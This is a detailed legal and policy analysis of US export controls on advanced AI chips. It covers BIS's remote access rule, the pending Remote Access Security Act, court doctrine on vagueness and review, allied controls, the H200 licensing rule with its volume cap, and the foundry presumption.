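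In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that people abroad do not receive an export of software when they use a program on a US server without downloading it, even if they work for a foreign government. BIS relied on the 2009 opinion but did not consider the rental of advanced chips in a third country.

Each opinion answered one company's questions about its own facts, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts could lead to different obligations. The opinions do not stop BIS from writing a new regulation, but for years they were the best public evidence of how BIS understood its powers. In 2026, export lawyers doubted that BIS could control rentals without a new law. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule narrows the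 old position but does not entirely overturn it.

### Regulating the chip instead of the service

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached the license requirement to exports, reexports and transfers of chips. Whether this is legally sound depends on when the Chinese customer becomes involved.

BIS's legal authority is strongest before the chips leave the United States. If a US seller knows that a shipment to Osaka will serve a large Shanghai tenant, the shipment is an export that BIS can license, and ECRA lets BIS restrict exports for listed end uses. The restriction applies to the export, and the tenant's remote access is only the reason for it.

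A tenant that arrives two years later is harder to deal with. ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a transfer can occur without the chips moving. BIS can argue that serving the Shanghai developer is a new end use. The operator can reply that it is still renting out the chips, as it always has, and that by BIS's own reasoning in 2009 the customer never receives them. A court would have to decide how specifically to define a "use". BIS probably has the better argument, because Congress let it list end uses and it has now described this one in detail, but a challenge to its authority would have some chance on this point.

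The weakest case is a data center that already had a large Chinese tenant on 19 November. If the tenant stays, nothing is shipped and nothing changes. BIS told such operators to get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", which is different from saying they will have broken the law. BIS can clearly restrict later shipments to them, so the wording may reflect doubts about whether it can forbid the existing service, though BIS has not said so.

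Operators also have good reason to dispute BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier projects with remote Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable", and Wiley's note says that US export controls did not bar remote access by Chinese customers before November 2026. That statement is too broad where the access supports weapons work, but for ordinary commercial rentals an operator could point out that BIS itself describes the November restrictions as "new".

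The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but that probably matters less because ECRA gives the president the basic power to control exports, and BIS issued the rule under its own name.

### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

A bill before the US Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would settle most of the dispute over legal authority to control remote access. It would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The term would cover a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten US security or foreign policy.

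BIS would then no longer need a shipment or a change of use to require a license, so it could require one for a tenant that had been in Osaka for years. It could also regulate a Chinese company abroad that uses chips in Texas remotely, which it cannot do under the November rule.

The bill would also allow controls on "negligent" access. The November rule requires "knowledge", which does not include simple carelessness. A BIS rule that used this new power in full could therefore penalize an operator that should have identified its tenant but did not. The bill would leave the standard for criminal liability unchanged. It would not restrict any rentals by itself, since BIS would still have to write the rules. The Commerce Department would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

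The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. The month before, two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* page lists the House bill as still in committee.

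The Remote Access Security Act might still pass as part of the annual defense bill. In July, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) circulated a report that three technology bills had gone into a package of amendments to the Senate version. But the Senate failed to take up the defense bill that month, in a 50 to 46 vote (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). In early December, Senator Jim Banks said the defense bill included export-control measures by Senators McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). McCormick and Cotton both sponsor the Senate version of the Act, but the article does not identify it as one of those measures. If the Act does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

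An operator could cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power, since Congress would not need to grant a power that BIS already had. Courts usually give this kind of argument little weight, because legislators often try to remove a doubt without agreeing that it is correct. Another bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse. Its sponsors said in June 2026 that existing controls did not adequately deal with cloud access, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Inadequate existing rules do not necessarily mean that BIS lacks the authority to write stronger ones.

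### When is a rule too vague?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give people a fair chance to know what it forbids. The leading case for business regulations is the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside*. The village required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Flipside, a shop that sold records, pipes and rolling papers, argued that it could not tell which of its goods required a license.

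The Court upheld the ordinance. It reasoned that a business can look up the rules before it acts and ask officials what they mean, so an economic regulation can be less precise than a law on speech. Judges also tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil instead of criminal. If a rule does not threaten constitutional rights, a company that attacks the whole rule before anyone has enforced it must show that the rule is vague in all its applications. (In *Johnson v. United States*, in 2015, the Court rejected the idea that a few clear cases always save a vague law, so this last hurdle may now be lower.)

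The Court added that a knowledge requirement can make vague wording less unfair. The main worry about a vague law is that it will punish someone who had no reason to think they were doing wrong. Without the knowledge requirement in the remote access rule, a careful US seller whose customer had hidden a Shanghai tenant could be penalized for a fact it had no way of finding out.

However, a company can know the facts and still be unsure what a rule's words mean. The Osaka operator knows how its network connects to Fukuoka but may not know whether the two sites count as "linked". A customer's "ultimate parent" can be unclear even to someone with full records of who owns its shares. A knowledge requirement therefore does little to address many of the industry's complaints about wording.

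Defendants have more protection in criminal cases because prosecutors must prove that a violation was willful, which courts generally take to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. An operator that honestly misread "linked" should not go to prison but could still face a civil penalty.

The remote access rule would probably survive a challenge to the whole rule. It has a numerical limit and a knowledge requirement, and it clearly covers many cases, such as a single Chinese company renting six times the limit to train a language model. The operator would do better to wait until BIS applied the rule to a doubtful case and then argue that it lacked fair notice that the rule applied.

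That argument would be even stronger if BIS tried to punish commercial rentals from before November 2026. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks because the regulator had tightened its policy on brief indecency after the broadcasts. Operators could similarly point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions. The argument would not help a US cloud company that had knowingly assisted with chemical weapons, because BIS expressly warned about that in 2009.

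### Lists can hide decisions too

A list avoids many of these questions when it relies on a formula, but some entries depend on how words are interpreted. In *United States v. Lachman* (2004), a federal appeals court upheld convictions for exporting equipment to India that could help make missile parts, rejecting the defendants' argument that the phrase "specially designed" in the list entry was too vague. The AI chip entry uses the phrase "designed or marketed" to separate data center chips from gaming chips. The village ordinance used the same phrase for drug equipment, and the Supreme Court took "designed" to refer to features the manufacturer built in and "marketed" to refer to how the seller deliberately promoted the item. A chip maker could expect a similar reading, though that would not settle the status of every borderline product.

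A more serious problem arises when officials decide privately what a list entry covers. Doli Pulungan tried to send 100 Leupold riflescopes to Indonesia without a license. The State Department's list of military goods included riflescopes "manufactured to military specifications", and an official testified that the department had decided this model qualified. The department had not published the decision, and the prosecution did not explain what criteria officials had used. The trial judge still told the jury to treat the matter as settled, and the jury convicted Pulungan.

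In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not proved the defendant knew the rifle scopes needed a license. The court also compared the use of a secret, unreviewable decision in a criminal trial to the methods of totalitarian governments. In *United States v. Wu* (2013), another appeals court threw out two convictions because the trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's later view of what its list covered.

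Both cases involved military goods and a different statute, so they do not decide anything about AI chips, but they show that publishing a list is not enough if buyers and sellers cannot work out what is on it. The TPP formula largely avoids this problem because a company can do the calculation itself and challenge the government's answer. The risk is greater for a chip whose status depends on how its maker markets it, or on a die area that only the maker knows.

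### Who can review BIS's reasons

Most federal agencies have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act. It usually requires them to publish a proposed regulation and answer comments before the regulation takes effect, and it lets courts strike down a decision that is arbitrary or lacks adequate evidence. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Act, including its provisions for judicial review.

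The exemption applies equally to list-based and end-use controls, so a chip maker that thinks the 4,800 TPP limit is irrational is no better placed to sue than an operator that thinks the same of the 12,000,000 limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the exemption to issue the 2022 chip entry and the 2026 remote access rule without waiting for comments. BIS also cited it when extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule.

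*Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to win without the usual right to review. The Commerce Department had put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company denied the allegation and argued that ECRA did not allow listings for human rights reasons. Because ECRA exempts these decisions from the usual review, a federal appeals court held that the company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear command in the statute, not just that it had probably misread the law. The court found that the company was unlikely to show this and refused to suspend the listing.

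A company can do much better when the ordinary law applies. In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi persuaded a federal judge to block the Defense Department from treating it as a Chinese military company. The department had no exemption from that law, so the judge could examine its evidence. He found that the evidence, which included an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI, was too weak.

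Despite BIS's exemption, companies can still bring constitutional claims, and defendants in criminal cases can argue that a rule exceeds ECRA or gives no fair notice. BIS must also offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. But a company may have to risk a violation to get that hearing, and few will do so when they need BIS's approval for their next shipment.

### The legal standing of "is informed" letters

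Although letters to single companies are informal, ECRA expressly allows BIS to tell people "individually by specific notice" that they need a license. Under the EAR, only senior officials can authorize such a notice, and BIS must follow a telephone notice with a written one within two working days.

A letter gives its recipient clear notice. If Nvidia had shipped H20s to China without a license after the April 2025 letter, it would have had little basis to argue that the rule was vague.

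The drawback is that the letter gets almost no outside scrutiny. BIS does not have to publish it or take public comments, and the recipient cannot ask a court to decide whether the evidence justified it. The public learned of the letters to Nvidia because the company had to inform its investors. A private company might have told nobody, and its competitors could then have kept selling similar chips without knowing that BIS considered such sales a risk. They would not have needed a license unless another rule applied.

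BIS can use a letter to address a problem that either kind of control has missed. The letter could name a chip just below the list's limits, as happened with the H20, or a customer that BIS suspects of planning a forbidden use. The recipient has the same limited rights to challenge the letter in both cases. A letter can't give BIS authority over rentals, because ECRA's notice provision covers exports. The Remote Access Security Act would extend that provision to remote access, allowing BIS to send a letter about a single tenant.

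### What allies can adopt

Other governments can adopt a US list by copying its technical limits into their own law. They do not have to accept American intelligence about any particular buyer, and they can apply the limits to every destination without naming China.

Governments have shared lists for decades through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agrees on which civilian items with military uses to control. But the group works by consensus and Russia, as a member, can block decisions, so the United States and its allies have increasingly acted outside it. In September 2024 BIS placed new controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, and exempted countries that adopted equivalent controls. Lists make such exemptions easy to write because BIS can compare two countries' entries line by line.

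Many allies also have catch-all controls, but these mostly concern weapons and military uses. In 2003 the Wassenaar members agreed to require permission to export unlisted items if the items were for military use in a country under an arms embargo and the government had told the exporter so. Several laws still follow that pattern.

| Place | What its end-use or end-user controls cover | What it has done about chips |
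|---|---|---|
| Japan | Unlisted goods for weapons of mass destruction or conventional arms | Added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its list in 2023 |
| Netherlands, under EU law | Unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in embargoed countries | Required licenses for some advanced lithography machines in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Weapons of mass destruction, and military or police use in embargoed countries, which include China for this purpose | Added some advanced chip technology to its list in 2024 |
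| Taiwan | Weapons programs, and exports to named companies | Added Huawei and SMIC to its list of named companies in 2025 |
| Malaysia | Unlisted items that the exporter knows or suspects are for a restricted activity | Used its catch-all in 2025 to require permits for exports of US AI chips |

All five could probably stop an exporter from sending AI chips to a Chinese missile program. The EU's authority is less certain for conventional weapons, because its embargo on China rests on a 1989 political declaration, and lawyers disagree about whether that triggers the catch-all. Malaysia's action shows that a government can use a catch-all quickly for AI chips, although Malaysia had strong reasons to satisfy Washington.

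None of these laws clearly covers the rental of chips for commercial AI work. They mainly control what leaves the country, and in the Osaka example the chips stay in Japan. The Japanese government could copy entry 3A090 to stop the operator from shipping H100s to Shanghai, but it would probably need a new law on cloud services to stop the operator from renting them out. The government would also have to decide whether to treat a customer differently because its parent company is Chinese.

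The United States instead claims jurisdiction over the chips wherever they are. It does this under list-based controls too, since a Japanese company needs a US license to resell an H100 to China. But the remote access rule can also require a Japanese company to seek US approval before serving a customer, even if Japanese law allows the service. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said it may downgrade the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion, so an allied government could come under pressure to police rentals before its legislature has authorized it to.

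## Rules that combine thresholds with conditions on use

BIS can combine a list with an end-use control by requiring a license for every chip above a threshold and attaching conditions on use to the license. The seller must apply even if it knows little about the buyer, and must collect information that BIS would otherwise have to find. BIS took this approach in January 2026 for chips such as Nvidia's H200. A year earlier, it had tried another combination by telling manufacturers to treat certain chips as restricted until someone showed that they weren't.

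### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The H200 is far above the list's limits, and BIS used to refuse nearly all applications for licenses to sell it to China. Under the rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, it reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both of these limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X only just meets them, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, so BIS probably set the new limits to include chips that were already on sale.

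A company would gain little by designing a new chip to fit just under these limits. According to the rule's summary, a chip qualifies only if it was commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The rule also caps a company's exports of a model to China and Macau at half of what it has shipped to US customers, for use in the United States, since the model's launch. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, has no US sales, so its cap would be zero. The cap may be the stronger barrier, because the certifications that applicants must provide do not repeat the availability condition.

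The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse a sale to a Chinese company's data center in another country. Alibaba therefore has a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Singapore.

To get case-by-case review, the applicant must also meet these conditions:

| What the applicant must show | Where the evidence comes from | How easily BIS can check it |
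|---|---|---|
| The chip performs no better than the application states | An independent US laboratory, which can test a sample from each batch | Easily, before export |
| Sales to China stay within the cap | The maker's sales records | Fairly easily |
| The exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from US customers | The maker's orders and production plans | With difficulty, since it has to judge what the factory would have made otherwise |
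| No military or weapons use, and no blacklisted parties | The applicant's confirmation, which relies heavily on the buyer | With great difficulty once the chips are in China |
| The buyer screens remote users, and the applicant lists those from China and seven other places | The buyer's procedures and customer records | With great difficulty |

The most reliable check is the test of the H200's speed, which is also the fact least in doubt because Nvidia already publishes it. The test may also be a way around the Constitution's ban on export taxes. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that testing brings foreign-made chips through the United States, where the government can charge a 25% import tariff on H200s and MI325Xs.

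The conditions on use are more ambitious than those in most end-use controls. If the buyer rents out the chips, the applicant must verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on them to any user not listed in the application, unless BIS agrees. The buyer also may not give military users remote access to these models. These terms apply even when a developer finds a military customer only after training a model.

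The rule also deals with part of the knowledge problem. Under an ordinary end-use control, a seller with no reason for suspicion can ship without learning who the remote users are. Under this rule, the seller must get their names from the buyer before BIS will consider the application on its merits. But if the buyer lies, the seller may pass on a false list in good faith.

CNAS considers the safeguards almost entirely unenforceable. Once chips are inside China, companies can move them, and Chinese law requires firms to assist the military and security services. CNAS therefore thinks it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to report a customer if that would conflict with the Communist Party's directives. CNAS opposes these sales, but its argument about verification does not depend on that opposition. As a partial remedy, CNAS suggests that BIS require location checks in the chips.

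### What the volume cap allows

The list has no limit on quantity. The cap adds one for sales to China, though the total it allows is large.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and assumes that 85% of them, or 1.7 million, were for use in the United States. Half of that is 850,000. AMD's MI325X adds the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s, for a total of roughly 890,000. By comparison, CNAS expects China's own factories to produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s in 2026.

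The 85% figure is rough because CNAS based it on where AI computing power was located in early 2025, not on records of H200 sales. If the true share were 70%, the total would be about 730,000. American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips, so the cap should grow slowly from here, which makes it more like a one-time allowance than an annual quota.

The cap also applies to each model separately, so a buyer can get more computing power by buying several models. CNAS estimates that exports could reach the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every eligible chip, including the H100. The cap is not a firm limit, because an application that exceeds it returns to the presumption of refusal, which officials can override. CNAS therefore describes the rule as a statement of current policy.

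### What BIS approved and what arrived

License records are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used a power in ECRA to publish some of them. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

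That is within about 1% of CNAS's January estimate. If CNAS was right, BIS approved almost everything the cap allowed, and the cap probably limited sales more than the review of individual buyers did. The match may be partly luck, since the estimate could easily be off by 100,000 chips.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the car maker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The four companies account for 31% of the total, and all are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted any serious security review.

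The approvals do not show that BIS broke its rule. The Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr. The January rule also uses the EAR's definition of a military end user, which is separate from the Pentagon's list. But a seller might reasonably have expected a condition against military use to exclude companies that another department considers military. The Commerce Department says the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

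The rigor of case-by-case review also depends on the officials who carry it out. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

Few of the chips have arrived. By May, BIS had cleared about 10 companies, but none had received any H200s, and in July Kessler told Congress there had been "very few" shipments. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records released in November mark the approvals "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

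The Chinese government is partly responsible. In January, CNAS cited reports that Chinese customs officials had told agents H200s could not enter the country. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China later began issuing import licenses case by case, but that most of each company's US allowance had to stay outside the mainland. That requirement conflicts with the US rule, under which BIS normally refuses sales to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

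There have been so few deliveries that nobody has had much chance to see whether the conditions on use work, and the low number is not itself evidence that they do.

### The foundry presumption

Until 2025, foundries could judge whether a chip was on the list only from their customers' answers and the red flag for designs with more than 50 billion transistors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security found several gaps in this system. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors still exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer can order dies with fewer transistors than that and hire another company to package them into a more powerful product. The customer's contract with the foundry may also forbid it to examine the design.

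The January 2025 foundry rule covers logic chips made with a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, which includes most modern processors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, and that the designer intends it for data centers. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that the second presumption affects the exemption for some chips not meant for data centers. A designer can no longer use that exemption just by telling the foundry that its chip is for gamers.

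The rule allows three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on BIS's approved list or has "authorized" status. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and let the foundry send BIS quarterly reports about them.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
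- A packaging company on BIS's approved list makes the same attestation.

The limit for packages without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. These increases are set by date rather than tied to the best American chip.

The foundry can estimate the number of transistors without the customer's design by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors its process can fit into each square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million per square millimetre, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two such dies in one package count as 50 billion, so the foundry cannot use this route.

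Most customers do not have to do this calculation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 approved packaging companies. Authorized status was meant to cover most other designers temporarily. BIS planned to tighten the terms of that status on 13 April 2026 but moved the date to 31 December. After that, a designer will have the status for only 180 days after it applies for full approval.

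### Why a foundry gains nothing from not knowing

Before the presumption, a foundry that exported a restricted chip without a license was breaking the rule even if its customer had lied. But BIS had to establish that the chip was restricted, and the proof might be in a designer's files in Beijing. Under the presumption, BIS no longer needs those files, because the foundry needs a license unless it can show that one of the three routes applies.

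CNAS describes the kind of case that the rule could prevent. Huawei, which is on the Entity List, probably used a Chinese company called Sophgo as a front to obtain nearly 3 million chips from TSMC for its Ascend 910B processor. Because a Chinese designer cannot have approved or authorized status, TSMC would have needed a license under the new rule unless it or an approved company packaged the chips and the finished product stayed within the transistor limit.

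The November 2026 rule further narrowed the options for designers without approved or authorized status. Morrison Foerster says the routes affected depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. A low transistor count may therefore no longer be enough for some designers. The rule protects better against fronts like Sophgo, but it makes manufacturing harder for a company that really is designing an ordinary phone chip.

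The presumption does not stop a foundry from making chips like the H20 for Nvidia, because Nvidia is an approved designer. Another designer could aim for 29 billion transistors, as Nvidia aimed for a TPP just below 2,400. BIS considers a chip that small very unlikely to be an advanced AI chip, but buyers could still link many of them together.

BIS could try a similar presumption for rentals. It might treat every large foreign data center as serving Chinese customers above the 12,000,000 TPP limit until the operator showed otherwise. This would be much harder to rebut, because a foundry can count the transistors in a package, while an operator would have to prove that none of its tenants was passing on computing power to someone else. There are also far more data centers than foundries that can make advanced chips. BIS notes how few such foundries there are in explaining why it gave them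 the reporting duties.

### Customers approved in advance

BIS can also investigate a buyer once and let many sellers rely on the result, through its Validated End User program. In October 2024 it extended the program to data centers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers, security and compliance procedures. The host country's government also had to give assurances that the technology would be safe.

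The seller could then check the buyer's name instead of having to judge how the chips will be used, which is harder. A server maker would no longer need to ask the Osaka operator about every tenant, because BIS would already have reviewed the operator's customers and its methods for screening new ones. The operator would also have a reason to keep good records and accept inspections, since it could otherwise lose a valuable status.

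However, BIS's approval of an operator needs continuing conditions, because the operator can take on a new tenant the next day. The regulations in force in August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, required some approved companies to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building data centers in new ones. Some could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a specified group of countries. BIS has since removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had revised the program, so these conditions may have changed. Both mainly controlled where the computing power was, so an operator could meet them while renting chips to a Chinese developer.

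Advance approval also favors large companies, which can spread the cost of one long review over many purchases. A small operator may need only one shipment, and its government may be slow to provide assurances. If BIS has too few staff to review applicants promptly, the program only moves the delay from the seller's license application to the buyer's request for approval.

The November 2026 exemption for US-owned buyers in Malaysia and four other countries applies the same idea with less work for BIS. BIS does not have to review each buyer, because the exemption depends on where the company or its parent is headquartered. But a US-owned data center can have Chinese tenants, so the remote access rule is still needed to cover them.

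### A safe harbour for careful sellers

A safe harbour would protect the seller without requiring BIS to approve the buyer. BIS would publish a set of checks, and a seller that completed them honestly would face no penalty if the customer later turned out to have lied. For example, sellers under the remote access rule might have to identify the owners of every large tenant and obtain an auditor's summary of the operator's bills.

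The AI Diffusion Rule came close to this with an exception for small amounts of computing power. According to a law firm's note on JD Supra, the buyer had to provide a certification and tell BIS when it reached its yearly allowance. Shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s, also required advance notice to BIS. Sellers knew from these terms which documents they needed, but they had no promise of protection if the buyer's certification was false. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how well the exception would have worked.

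A real safe harbour could prevent many refusals of lawful sales. In the earlier example, a seller stood to make $2 million on a $20 million sale with a 4% chance of a violation. The seller refused because the expected cost was $2.05 million ($50,000 of checks plus 4% of a possible $50 million loss). If a safe harbour required $150,000 of checks but cut the chance of a penalty to 0.5%, the expected cost would fall to $0.4 million ($150,000 plus 0.5% of $50 million) and the sale would go ahead. On a $1 million sale with a $100,000 profit, however, the checks alone would cost more than the seller would earn, so small buyers would need a simpler set.

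One objection to a safe harbour is that sellers would do only the listed checks. Smugglers could also read the list and prepare the right documents. BIS could reduce this risk by withdrawing protection from any seller that ignored a clear warning sign, but sellers would then have to decide what counts as clear, which would bring back some of the uncertainty the safe harbour was meant to remove. A short list of warning signs that always end the protection would be more predictable than a general duty to be suspicious.

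### Who bears the cost

| Design | Weakness it reduces | Weakness it keeps | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | A list's disregard for quantity and use | Reliance on Chinese buyers' honesty, and wide discretion for officials | Exporters, and buyers if exporters pass on the 25% tariff |
| Foundry presumption | False claims about a chip's performance | Chips that really are just below the limits | Foundries, and designers without approved status |
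| Customers approved in advance | Repeated checks by every seller | Tenants that change after approval | Data center operators and BIS |
| Safe harbour | Refusals caused by fear of penalties | Customers that prepare convincing lies | Sellers, and the public when a lie succeeds |

BIS expected the January 2026 rule to add 100 license applications and a total of 28.3 hours of paperwork a year, or about 17 minutes per application. But an applicant has to hire a laboratory, count its US sales since the chip's launch and get a Chinese company to provide a list of its customers.
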